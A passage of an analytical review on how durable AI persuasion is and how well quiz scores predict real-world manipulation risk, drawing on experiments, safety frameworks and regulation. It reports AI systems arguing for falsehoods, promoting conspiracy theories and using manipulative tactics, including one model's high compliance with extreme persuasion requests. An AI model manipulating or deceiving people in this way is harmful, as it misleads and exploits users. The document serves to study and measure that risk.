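Some of the fading happens within days. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (*Processing political misinformation*, 2017) had 1,776 Americans rate four true and four false statements by Donald Trump, then read a short explanation of whether each was true. Some people rated the statements again immediately and others a week later. Both Democrats and Republicans changed their beliefs a good deal at first, but the change was smaller after a week.

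Political bias doesn't explain this very well. Democrats had a political motive to remember that Trump had been wrong, yet after a week they too had drifted back towards believing his false statements. The delay also gave Trump's supporters time to reconsider their opinion of him, but it changed only slightly, which the researchers attributed to ordinary fluctuation.

Forgetting is a better explanation for why corrected beliefs return. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, followed 612 people for a month, most of whom had seen 16 false claims corrected and 16 true ones confirmed. How well people remembered which claims were false accounted for 66% of the variation in how far their beliefs returned to their starting point. Over the month, the share of answers in which people had forgotten the correction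 quadrupled, while the share in which they remembered it but rejected it stayed about the same.

Memory and belief are hard to separate, though. Someone who has gone back to believing a claim may assume the researchers had called it true, in which case the belief would have caused the memory error rather than resulted from it.

### Do false answers last longer than corrections?

A deceptive quiz partner tells people that a false answer is true rather than correcting one, and this difference could affect how long the change in belief lasts. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, compared 20 myths with 20 facts, most of them about everyday matters. They tested separate groups immediately, after half an hour and after a week. A second experiment, with people over 50, added a three-week delay.

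After the corrections, belief in the myths rebounded within a week. Belief in the facts held for a week, but in the second experiment it then faded about as much as the effect of the corrections did. The researchers suggest that repeating a myth in order to correct it makes it more familiar, and that people who forget it was labelled false may take that familiarity as a sign that it is true. When a statement is true, familiarity supports the correct judgement.

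If that is right, a lie from a chatbot could outlast a fact-check of the same size, since the chatbot presents the lie as a fact. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that most of the difference between facts and myths disappeared when they compared claims that people had initially found equally believable, so the case for longer-lasting lies is fairly weak. A second finding from the myth experiments, that detailed explanations lasted longer than bare verdicts, has better support. Most AI persuaders give a lot of detail.

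The persistence ratio also depends on the comparison group. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* illustrates this with results from participants who read only a fact-check, only the false claim, both or neither.

| Comparison | Effect on belief at once | Effect after a delay | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check alone, against neither | −1.92 | −0.30 | 16% |
| Claim and fact-check, against claim alone | −1.96 | −1.24 | 63% |

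The fact-checks did about equally well at first. After the delay, belief in the false claim had risen among people who had read only the claim, so a fact-check that prevented this rise still looked useful. There was no such rise to prevent among people who had not read the claim, and a single ratio for "fact-checks" would hide this difference.

Outside experiments, people also keep receiving new information. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, in *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, found that a fact-check in January 2021 lowered belief in false claims about election fraud, with no sign that it worked less well on Trump's supporters. Yet many of his supporters still believed in widespread fraud in 2022. The researchers also recorded what people read online around the 2020 election. Trump's supporters viewed an average of 8.9 articles that left fraud claims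 unquestioned and 3.5 that challenged them with evidence. Even a remembered correction would have had to compete with such articles. A chatbot's lie would likewise have to compete with a person's usual reading if that reading contradicted it.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The most durable effects on belief come from conversations in which AI argued against conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported these effects in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, for example that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Each person described the theory in their own words, explained what evidence had convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100.

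GPT-4 Turbo spent three rounds of conversation trying to talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, answering the evidence they had given for it. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated. The conversations lowered belief by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically have ended at about 64. When the researchers surveyed people again after ten days and two months, the effect had not detectably shrunk. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the AI had not discussed, also fell somewhat.

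A persistence ratio near 100% after two months is remarkable compared with that of the COVID-19 fact-checks. One possible reason is that the AI's replies were easier to remember because they were detailed and addressed each person's own reasons. In later work, the same researchers found that the conversations largely stopped working when the model could not use facts and evidence. But detail can't be the whole explanation, because AI conversations about politics were also full of facts, and their effects faded. People may also hear fewer new arguments about a decades-old conspiracy theory than about tax or immigration.

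People may also have remembered their previous answer and repeated it. Someone who has told a researcher that their belief is down to 64 may feel some pressure to give a similar number later. This could make a change look more lasting than it is in any study that questions the same people immediately and again after a delay. Swire and her co-authors avoided the problem in their experiments on myths by testing different people at each delay, and a repeat of the conspiracy study could do the same.

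The two-month result also concerns beliefs that AI weakened with mostly accurate evidence. Other experiments have shown that AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories, but the two-month result does not show that a belief AI created would last as long as the doubts it raised.

### Political opinions

Political opinions fall in between. In the first of the UK experiments with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. This is close to the 38% that remained after about five weeks in Chen and colleagues' tuition experiment. In that experiment, the video's effect faded about as much as the chatbot conversation's, which gives no reason to think that AI persuasion lasts longer than other kinds.

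The US election study is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues recontacted people more than a month after they had talked to an AI supporting Harris or Trump, and report that slightly more than a third of the effect persisted (coefficient 0.34, 95% interval 0.23 to 0.44). They estimated this from how closely each person's change at recontact followed that person's immediate change, adjusting for the first answer, rather than by comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups at recontact.

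This method's advantage is statistical power. In the researchers' simulations, it recovered the true persistence ratio and found lasting effects that a comparison of groups often missed. But the simulations assumed that each person's first answer measured their opinion perfectly, and real survey answers are noisier.

Suppose that the AI had persuaded nobody, and that people's answers merely wobbled around fixed opinions. Someone whose first answer happened to be too low would tend to answer higher a few minutes later and also a month later, which looks like a lasting change. Adjusting for the first answer doesn't remove the problem, because the second answer still contains extra information about the person's real opinion. If *V* is the variance of real opinions and *N* the variance of the noise in each answer, the method would give a coefficient of

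**V / (2V + N)**

This is nearly 0.5 when there is little noise and 0.33 when there is as much noise as real variation. A coefficient of 0.34 is therefore weak evidence that persuasion lasted. Lin and colleagues argue that outside events are unlikely to have distorted the result, since the first two answers were only about eight minutes apart, but this argument does not cover noise in the answers.

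Comparing the randomly assigned groups is safer. In that comparison, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained. This is less than one point on the 100-point scale and could be due to chance. The results for vote choice vary even more.

| Stated vote | Gap between groups at once (pp) | Gap at recontact (pp) | Share left, comparing groups | Share left, by the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
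| For Harris | 3.06 | 2.97 | 97% | 50% |
| For Trump | 2.22 | 0.04 | 2% | 63% |

With effects of 2 or 3 pp and a margin of error of about 2.5 pp at recontact, the study was too small to measure how much of the pro-Harris or pro-Trump AI's effect remained. The results therefore don't show that only the pro-Harris AI had a lasting effect.

The effects of television advertising seem to fade faster. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment during the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. The incumbent Rick Perry's campaign let the researchers randomise when and where its first ads ran, and they polled voters throughout. The ads had a strong effect on support for Perry in the week they aired, but the effect had almost disappeared a week or two later.

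The effect on the UK participants seems more durable than that, with 36–42% remaining after a month, but the settings differed. The ads reached people at home during a contested race, while the UK participants spent several minutes concentrating on one issue. A fairer test would randomly assign voters to an ad, a conversation with an AI or neither, then follow them through a campaign.

### Two measurements fit more than one kind of decay

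Forecasters often summarise a fading effect by its *half-life*, the time it takes to halve. If an effect loses the same fraction of what remains each day, which is called exponential decay, then

**half-life = days elapsed × ln 2 / −ln(share left)**

For the UK experiment, 36% remaining after 30 days gives a half-life of about 20 days (30 × 0.693 / 1.022), and 42% gives about 24 days.

The calculation assumes a particular shape for the decline, but the researchers measured the effect only twice, immediately and a month later, and many curves fit both measurements. For example, most of the effect might disappear in the first week, while the rest might last for years. This could happen if some people found an argument that they kept using, while others went along with the chatbot only briefly.

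The table compares the two possibilities for an initial effect of 10 percentage points, 39% of which remains after 30 days. In the second row, the temporary part has a half-life of three days.

| Kind of decay | At once | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential decay | 10 pp | 8.0 pp | 3.9 pp | 0.6 pp |
| Quick drop to a lasting remainder | 10 pp | 5.1 pp | 3.9 pp | 3.9 pp |

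For an election three months away, one curve predicts more than six times the effect of the other. A third survey would settle which curve is right, while adding participants at day 0 and day 30 would not. The survey could be cheap, because the curves already differ by about 3 percentage points after a week.

Evidence from longer delays is mixed. In the contests between AI and expert human persuaders, most or all of the AI's effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed people again months later, which suggests that the effects keep decaying. The Florida canvassing conversations about transgender people still had an effect after three months. The studies differed in both subject and method, so it would be risky to assume that every kind of persuasion fades at the same rate.

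### Who comes back

Recontact studies also lose participants. In *COVID-19 myth-busting*, Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022) tested ways of correcting myths with 2,215 people in the UK. At the follow-up, at least six days later, 1,291 remained, a loss of 42%.

The persistence ratio becomes biased when people who return for the second survey differ from those who don't, whereas losing people at random only makes the results less precise. Suppose that half of the people in an experiment keep the whole of a 10 pp effect and the other half lose all of it, so the true persistence ratio is 50%. If everyone in the first half returns but only half of the others do, two-thirds of those who return will have kept the effect, and the measured ratio will be 67%. Attentive people might well be more likely both to remember an argument and to answer a second survey.

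Trying to persuade people could also make some of them drop out of the study. If those who disliked arguing with a chatbot refuse the second survey, the people left in the treatment group will be more agreeable than those left in the control group, and random assignment will no longer guarantee a fair comparison.

Researchers can check how much dropout matters by making the pessimistic assumption that everyone who dropped out went back to their original opinion. About 16% of Lin and colleagues' participants did not return. Under that assumption, the estimated share of the opinion change that remained fell from 34% to 25%. This check accounts for dropout but not for noise in the answers of people who did return.

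### Acts, habits and timing

A vote or a donation stands even if the person later loses interest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI persuaded people to sign petitions. Those people may have lost interest the next morning, but the campaign groups still had their signatures, and could use their email addresses to ask them for something else.

A habit can fade, because it consists of many acts. If the effect on a daily habit decays exponentially, the total number of extra acts per person is

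**effect on the first day × half-life / ln 2**

Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who take a daily supplement by 10 percentage points on the first day, and the effect has a half-life of 22 days. The total effect is about 0.1 × 22 / 0.693, or 3.2 extra doses per person. Doubling the half-life would double that number. A researcher who measured only whether people bought the first bottle would miss these extra doses, and one who measured only people's opinions a month later might not realise they had taken the supplement in the meantime.

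The effect on a single act with a fixed date, such as voting, depends on how much of the shift remains on that date. With the same half-life, a conversation that shifts votes by 10 pp three months before an election leaves about 0.6 pp on election day, while one that shifts them by 2 pp the day before leaves 1.9 pp. If someone fills in a postal ballot right after talking to a chatbot, their vote reflects the whole effect, even if they later change their mind.

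Short-lived effects are therefore not much reassurance when a persuader can choose when to act. They are more reassuring when it can't, as with an assistant that has to wait for users to bring up politics. Fact-checks also depend on timing. One may not reach people in time to undo a false claim made on the eve of a vote, and the effect of one published weeks earlier may have worn off by then.

The quiz experiments provide no persistence ratio because none of them retested people after a delay. Quiz takers learned the right answers at the end, so a survey a month later would measure the combined effect of the lie and the correction. To measure the lie alone, the researchers would have to leave people misinformed for a month. It would be easier to test how long truthful persuasion lasts, by recording how many people still gave the right answer to a question they would otherwise have got wrong.

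## What a quiz score can add to a forecast of manipulation risk

Google DeepMind's 2024 persuasion tests included a quiz, but the company now judges whether a model is dangerously manipulative by the model's effects on people's opinions and actions. Regulators also care mostly about outcomes that a quiz doesn't measure. A forecaster who has only a quiz score needs to know how well it predicts those outcomes.

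### What companies and regulators look at

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, its procedure for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Under version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm can reasonably be expected as a result. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

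A model that meets the threshold can still go on sale after the company considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and whether other public models already have the same capability. The company therefore takes into account how many people the model could reach, but mainly after the model's effect on individuals has raised concern.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. In a study of 610 people in the UK, some talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments. The company measured changes in people's opinion scores and their willingness to sign a petition or donate to a cause, and compared the groups using *odds ratios*. For example, if 34% of people sign after reading the cards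 and 40% sign after talking to the AI, the odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (34/66), or about 1.3.

Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not detectably better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its results were not close to the level at which the company would investigate further.

The study could have missed a fairly large difference between the two models. At most 421 people talked to each model. If about 40% of them signed, the gap in signing rates had to be at least about 9.5 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

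A year later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assessed that model against the manipulation threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses, alongside help with weapons and hacking.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and said it would address it through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. In some of its earlier tests, human raters scored how persuasive a model's arguments were, or one model tried to persuade another to hand over money. Neither kind of test measured whether a person changed their mind or took any action.

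The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers beliefs as well as behaviour. Companies that sign it must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, particularly of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI signed the code, so it committed to assessing manipulation even though it had taken persuasion off its own list of risks.

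Experiments can't directly test for the harm that the law describes because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause people significant harm. They have to substitute small acts, such as giving up part of a bonus.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, relies mainly on evidence about beliefs. It concludes that in experiments, AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. It also finds that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not widely.

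### The test a proxy has to pass

Medical researchers also rely on substitutes, because it can take years to see whether a drug saves lives. They often measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, and call it a *surrogate*.

A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs in people whose heartbeats the drugs had already steadied. The drugs raised the death rate, with 63 deaths among the 755 patients who took them and 26 among the 743 who took a placebo.

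In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment should tell you nothing more about the final outcome. For a quiz answer and a petition, the test is

**P(signs | quiz answer, persuader) = P(signs | quiz answer)**

where P is the probability that someone signs, given whatever comes after the bar.

Suppose 30% of people who give a certain quiz answer sign the petition, as do 20% of everyone else. If these rates are the same whether or not people talked to a chatbot, the quiz passes the test, because the chatbot affects signing only by changing answers. But if 45% of people who gave that answer after talking to the chatbot signed, compared with 30% of those who gave it unprompted, the chatbot also affected signing in a way the quiz did not measure. In the path model, the quiz passes only if the chatbot's direct effect on action is zero.

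No study has recorded both people's quiz answers and their actions after the same attempt at persuasion, so nobody has tested whether changes in answers predict changes in actions. Even such a study would need careful interpretation, because researchers can randomly assign who meets a persuader but not which answers people then give.

The closest evidence suggests that quiz answers would fail to predict actions. In the petition studies, some prompts produced many more signatures with almost no change in support. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a different mismatch in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Their AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it, and changed average belief substantially in both directions. But the AI's arguments against the theory had a large effect on the mock social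 media posts participants wrote, while its arguments for the theory had little.

If people's beliefs determined what they posted, we would expect similar shifts in belief to have similar effects on their posts. This is not a clear failure of Prentice's test, though, because the relationship could be uneven. Someone who has gone from unsure to fairly convinced may still write a cautious post, while someone who has gone from unsure to doubtful may readily say so. The posts were also only an exercise, and people might post differently to their own followers.

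Prentice's test is so strict that few surrogates in medicine pass it, so researchers also compare many trials to see whether the treatments that most improve the surrogate also most improve the final outcome. The correlation across trials is the medical version of a condition-level correlation. IQWiG, the German institute that evaluates medical treatments, accepts a surrogate if the 95% interval for this correlation lies above 0.85 and rejects it if the interval lies below 0.7.

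By IQWiG's standard, support for a petition would be an unacceptable surrogate for signing it, because the combined interval from the two petition studies had an upper limit of about 0.5. The standard can't be applied to quiz answers as a surrogate for signing, because no such interval is available.

### How far a score should move a forecast

A proxy can fail both medical standards and still tell a forecaster something. Suppose that quiz effects and effects on action have a correlation of *r* across models, and that both roughly follow a bell curve. Learning a model's quiz effect then reduces the uncertainty about its effect on action to

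**√(1 − r²)**

of what it was. At *r* = 0.2, the uncertainty shrinks by only 2%. At *r* = 0.8, it shrinks by 40%.

The best guess also moves:

**revised guess = prior guess + r × spread of action effects × quiz score**

Here, the spread is the standard deviation of action effects across models, and the quiz score is how many standard deviations the model is above the average.

A forecaster might ask whether a new model will raise petition signing by more than 25 pp in an experiment like the second petition study. The average effect in that study was 19.7 pp, so the forecaster might start with a guess of 20 pp. If the standard deviation across models is 4 pp, then 25 pp is 1.25 standard deviations above the guess, and the probability of exceeding it is 11%.

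The model then takes a quiz and scores two standard deviations above average, which about one model in 44 would do. If *r* is 0.2, the best guess rises by 0.2 × 4 × 2 = 1.6 pp, to 21.6 pp, and the standard deviation falls from 4 pp to 3.9 pp. The probability of exceeding 25 pp rises to 19%.

| Correlation between quiz and action effects | Uncertainty left | Probability of passing 25 pp | Chance that the better of two models on the quiz is also better at getting action |
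|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 19% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 39% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 72% | 80% |

The last column, calculated as ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, matters most to a developer deciding which of two models needs stronger safeguards. At a correlation of 0.2, choosing by quiz score would be right about 56% of the time, only slightly better than tossing a coin.

The forecaster also has to decide which row to use. The average correlation among the eight automated tests was 0.25, and the pooled correlation between support and signing was 0.09. Both suggest a row near the top, but neither measures the correlation between quiz answers and real actions, which could still be 0.5. A forecaster who considers 0, 0.2 and 0.5 equally likely can average the three probabilities, which gives about 23%. An outstanding quiz score would then roughly double the forecast, although the model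 would still probably fall short of 25 pp.

Low scores need more care, because a model can get one by refusing to lie. If *r* is 0.5 and a model scores two standard deviations below average, the formula lowers the best guess from 20 pp to 16 pp. But asking someone to sign a petition doesn't require lying, so a refusal to argue for wrong answers is no reason to expect fewer signatures. The forecaster should use the model's success rate when it does argue as asked, and separately estimate how often it would refuse the task in question.

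A forecast about a whole society has a bigger source of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of 2 about the effect per conversation and by a factor of 10 about the number of conversations. If the errors are independent, they combine on a logarithmic scale as

**√(0.30² + 1.00²) ≈ 1.04**

A perfect quiz, which removed all uncertainty about the effect per conversation, would reduce this to 1.00, or by about 4%.

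### What a quiz is good for

Used for narrower questions, a quiz can be quite informative.

| Question about a model | Can a quiz answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will it argue for falsehoods when told to? | Yes | Its messages show this, whether or not anyone believes them |
| Is it better than people at changing low-stakes factual answers? | Yes | Human persuaders can do exactly the same task |
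| Is it better at this than the previous version? | Yes, with enough answers | The questions and the type of participant can stay the same |
| Can it get supporters to act? | No | Quiz takers have no cause to support and nothing to sign |
| Can it change people's values? | No | Someone can accept a fact without changing their priorities |
| Will its influence last? | Not without recontact | The usual quiz ends within the hour and then reveals the answers |
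| How many people will it influence? | No | Researchers choose and pay the audience |

Willingness to argue for falsehoods is the easiest of these to track, because it doesn't require human participants. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation, but not whether they would succeed. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, an improvement on earlier releases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without being tricked into it.

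Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro are consistent with this. The model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without instructions to persuade, but the company saw no sign that it had become more effective at manipulation.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 65% to 70% between two versions, researchers would need about 1,400 answers for each. At ten questions per person, that is 140 people per version, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to be similar. An experiment on petitions would need many more people, since each person provides a single yes or no.

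A sudden jump in a model's quiz score is a good reason to run a larger test of its influence on opinions and actions. That test may be needed even if the score stays the same, because the model could still have become much better at getting people to sign petitions.

### Simulated people may be easier to persuade

Researchers could make any of these tests cheaper by replacing the participants with language models. *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) checked how well this works for environmental behaviour, such as using less single-use plastic. It compared three groups of about 1,200: real American adults, simulated copies with the real participants' traits and backgrounds, and invented people.

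Real people, simulated copies of real people and invented people each read a fixed statement, talked to a standard chatbot or talked to one that adapted to them. The messages used one of four strategies, such as appealing to morality or asking people to imagine their future selves. The simulated copies and invented people changed their stance significantly, while the real people barely changed theirs. The copies resembled real people more closely than the invented people did, but their responses still overstated the effects.

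A simulation can exaggerate how much people are swayed and still rank models correctly. If simulated people always shifted three times as far as real people, the same model would rank first with both. But when real people barely shift, most of the differences between conditions are noise, so there is hardly any human ranking to reproduce. The automated tests by Dementaviciute and colleagues might therefore show which models are best at persuading other models rather than people, and the low correlations between those tests might not hold for people.

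This result covers only one subject and conversations of at most five rounds. Chatbots have changed real people's views much more on other subjects, so simulations might be more accurate there. For now, it seems sensible to do as Google DeepMind does and use simulated users to count how often a model tries to manipulate someone, and real people to measure whether it succeeds. Counting attempts only requires a simulated user to keep the conversation going, not to change its mind as a person would.

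### The study that would settle the ranking question

To find out whether quiz scores rank models correctly, researchers would have to measure every outcome in the same conditions. Each condition would pair a model with an instruction, such as to rely on facts or to ask for a commitment. Within each condition, researchers would randomly assign some people to a factual quiz and others to a conversation about a real petition. Afterward, the petition group would rate their support for the petition, their general values and their intention to act, and then have the chance to sign and donate.

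Different people would do the two tasks, so that noticing a lie during the quiz couldn't spoil the conversation about the petition. A smaller group could do both in random order, which would also let the researchers try Prentice's test. One control group would chat about something unrelated, and a second would have a neutral conversation about the petition.

The researchers would survey people again after a week, a month and three months, ideally contacting a different random group each time. They would publish the quiz ranking before looking at the signatures, so that they couldn't choose a scoring method to fit them.

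The number of conditions needed to detect a correlation of *r* is

**n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3**

where *z* is *r* converted in the same way as for the petition studies' intervals. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that exists. For *r* = 0.5, *z* is 0.549 and *n* is 29. The petition studies had 15 and 8 conditions.

The formula applies when researchers know each condition's effects exactly. If 70% of the observed variation in both quiz effects and effects on signing reflects real differences between conditions, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.35, and the study would need more than twice as many conditions.

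| True correlation | Conditions needed without noise | Conditions needed with this much noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 176 |

Keeping the noise that low also takes a lot of people. If the true effects on signing varied by about 3 pp between conditions, the petition would need about 600 people per condition. The quiz might need only 100 per condition, since each person answers several questions. With 62 conditions, the total would be about 43,000 people before adding the control groups. The study would be expensive, but the UK experiments with 19 models were about as large, with 42,357 people.

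Finding enough models may be harder than finding enough people. If most of the 62 conditions were different prompts for the same few models, the study would mainly show whether quiz scores can rank prompts. A developer usually wants to rank models, and for that purpose three prompts tested on one model count as one model. With 20 models and no noise, researchers would have only a 62% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. They could increase the number of models by including older versions and by training several variants of an open model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the UK.
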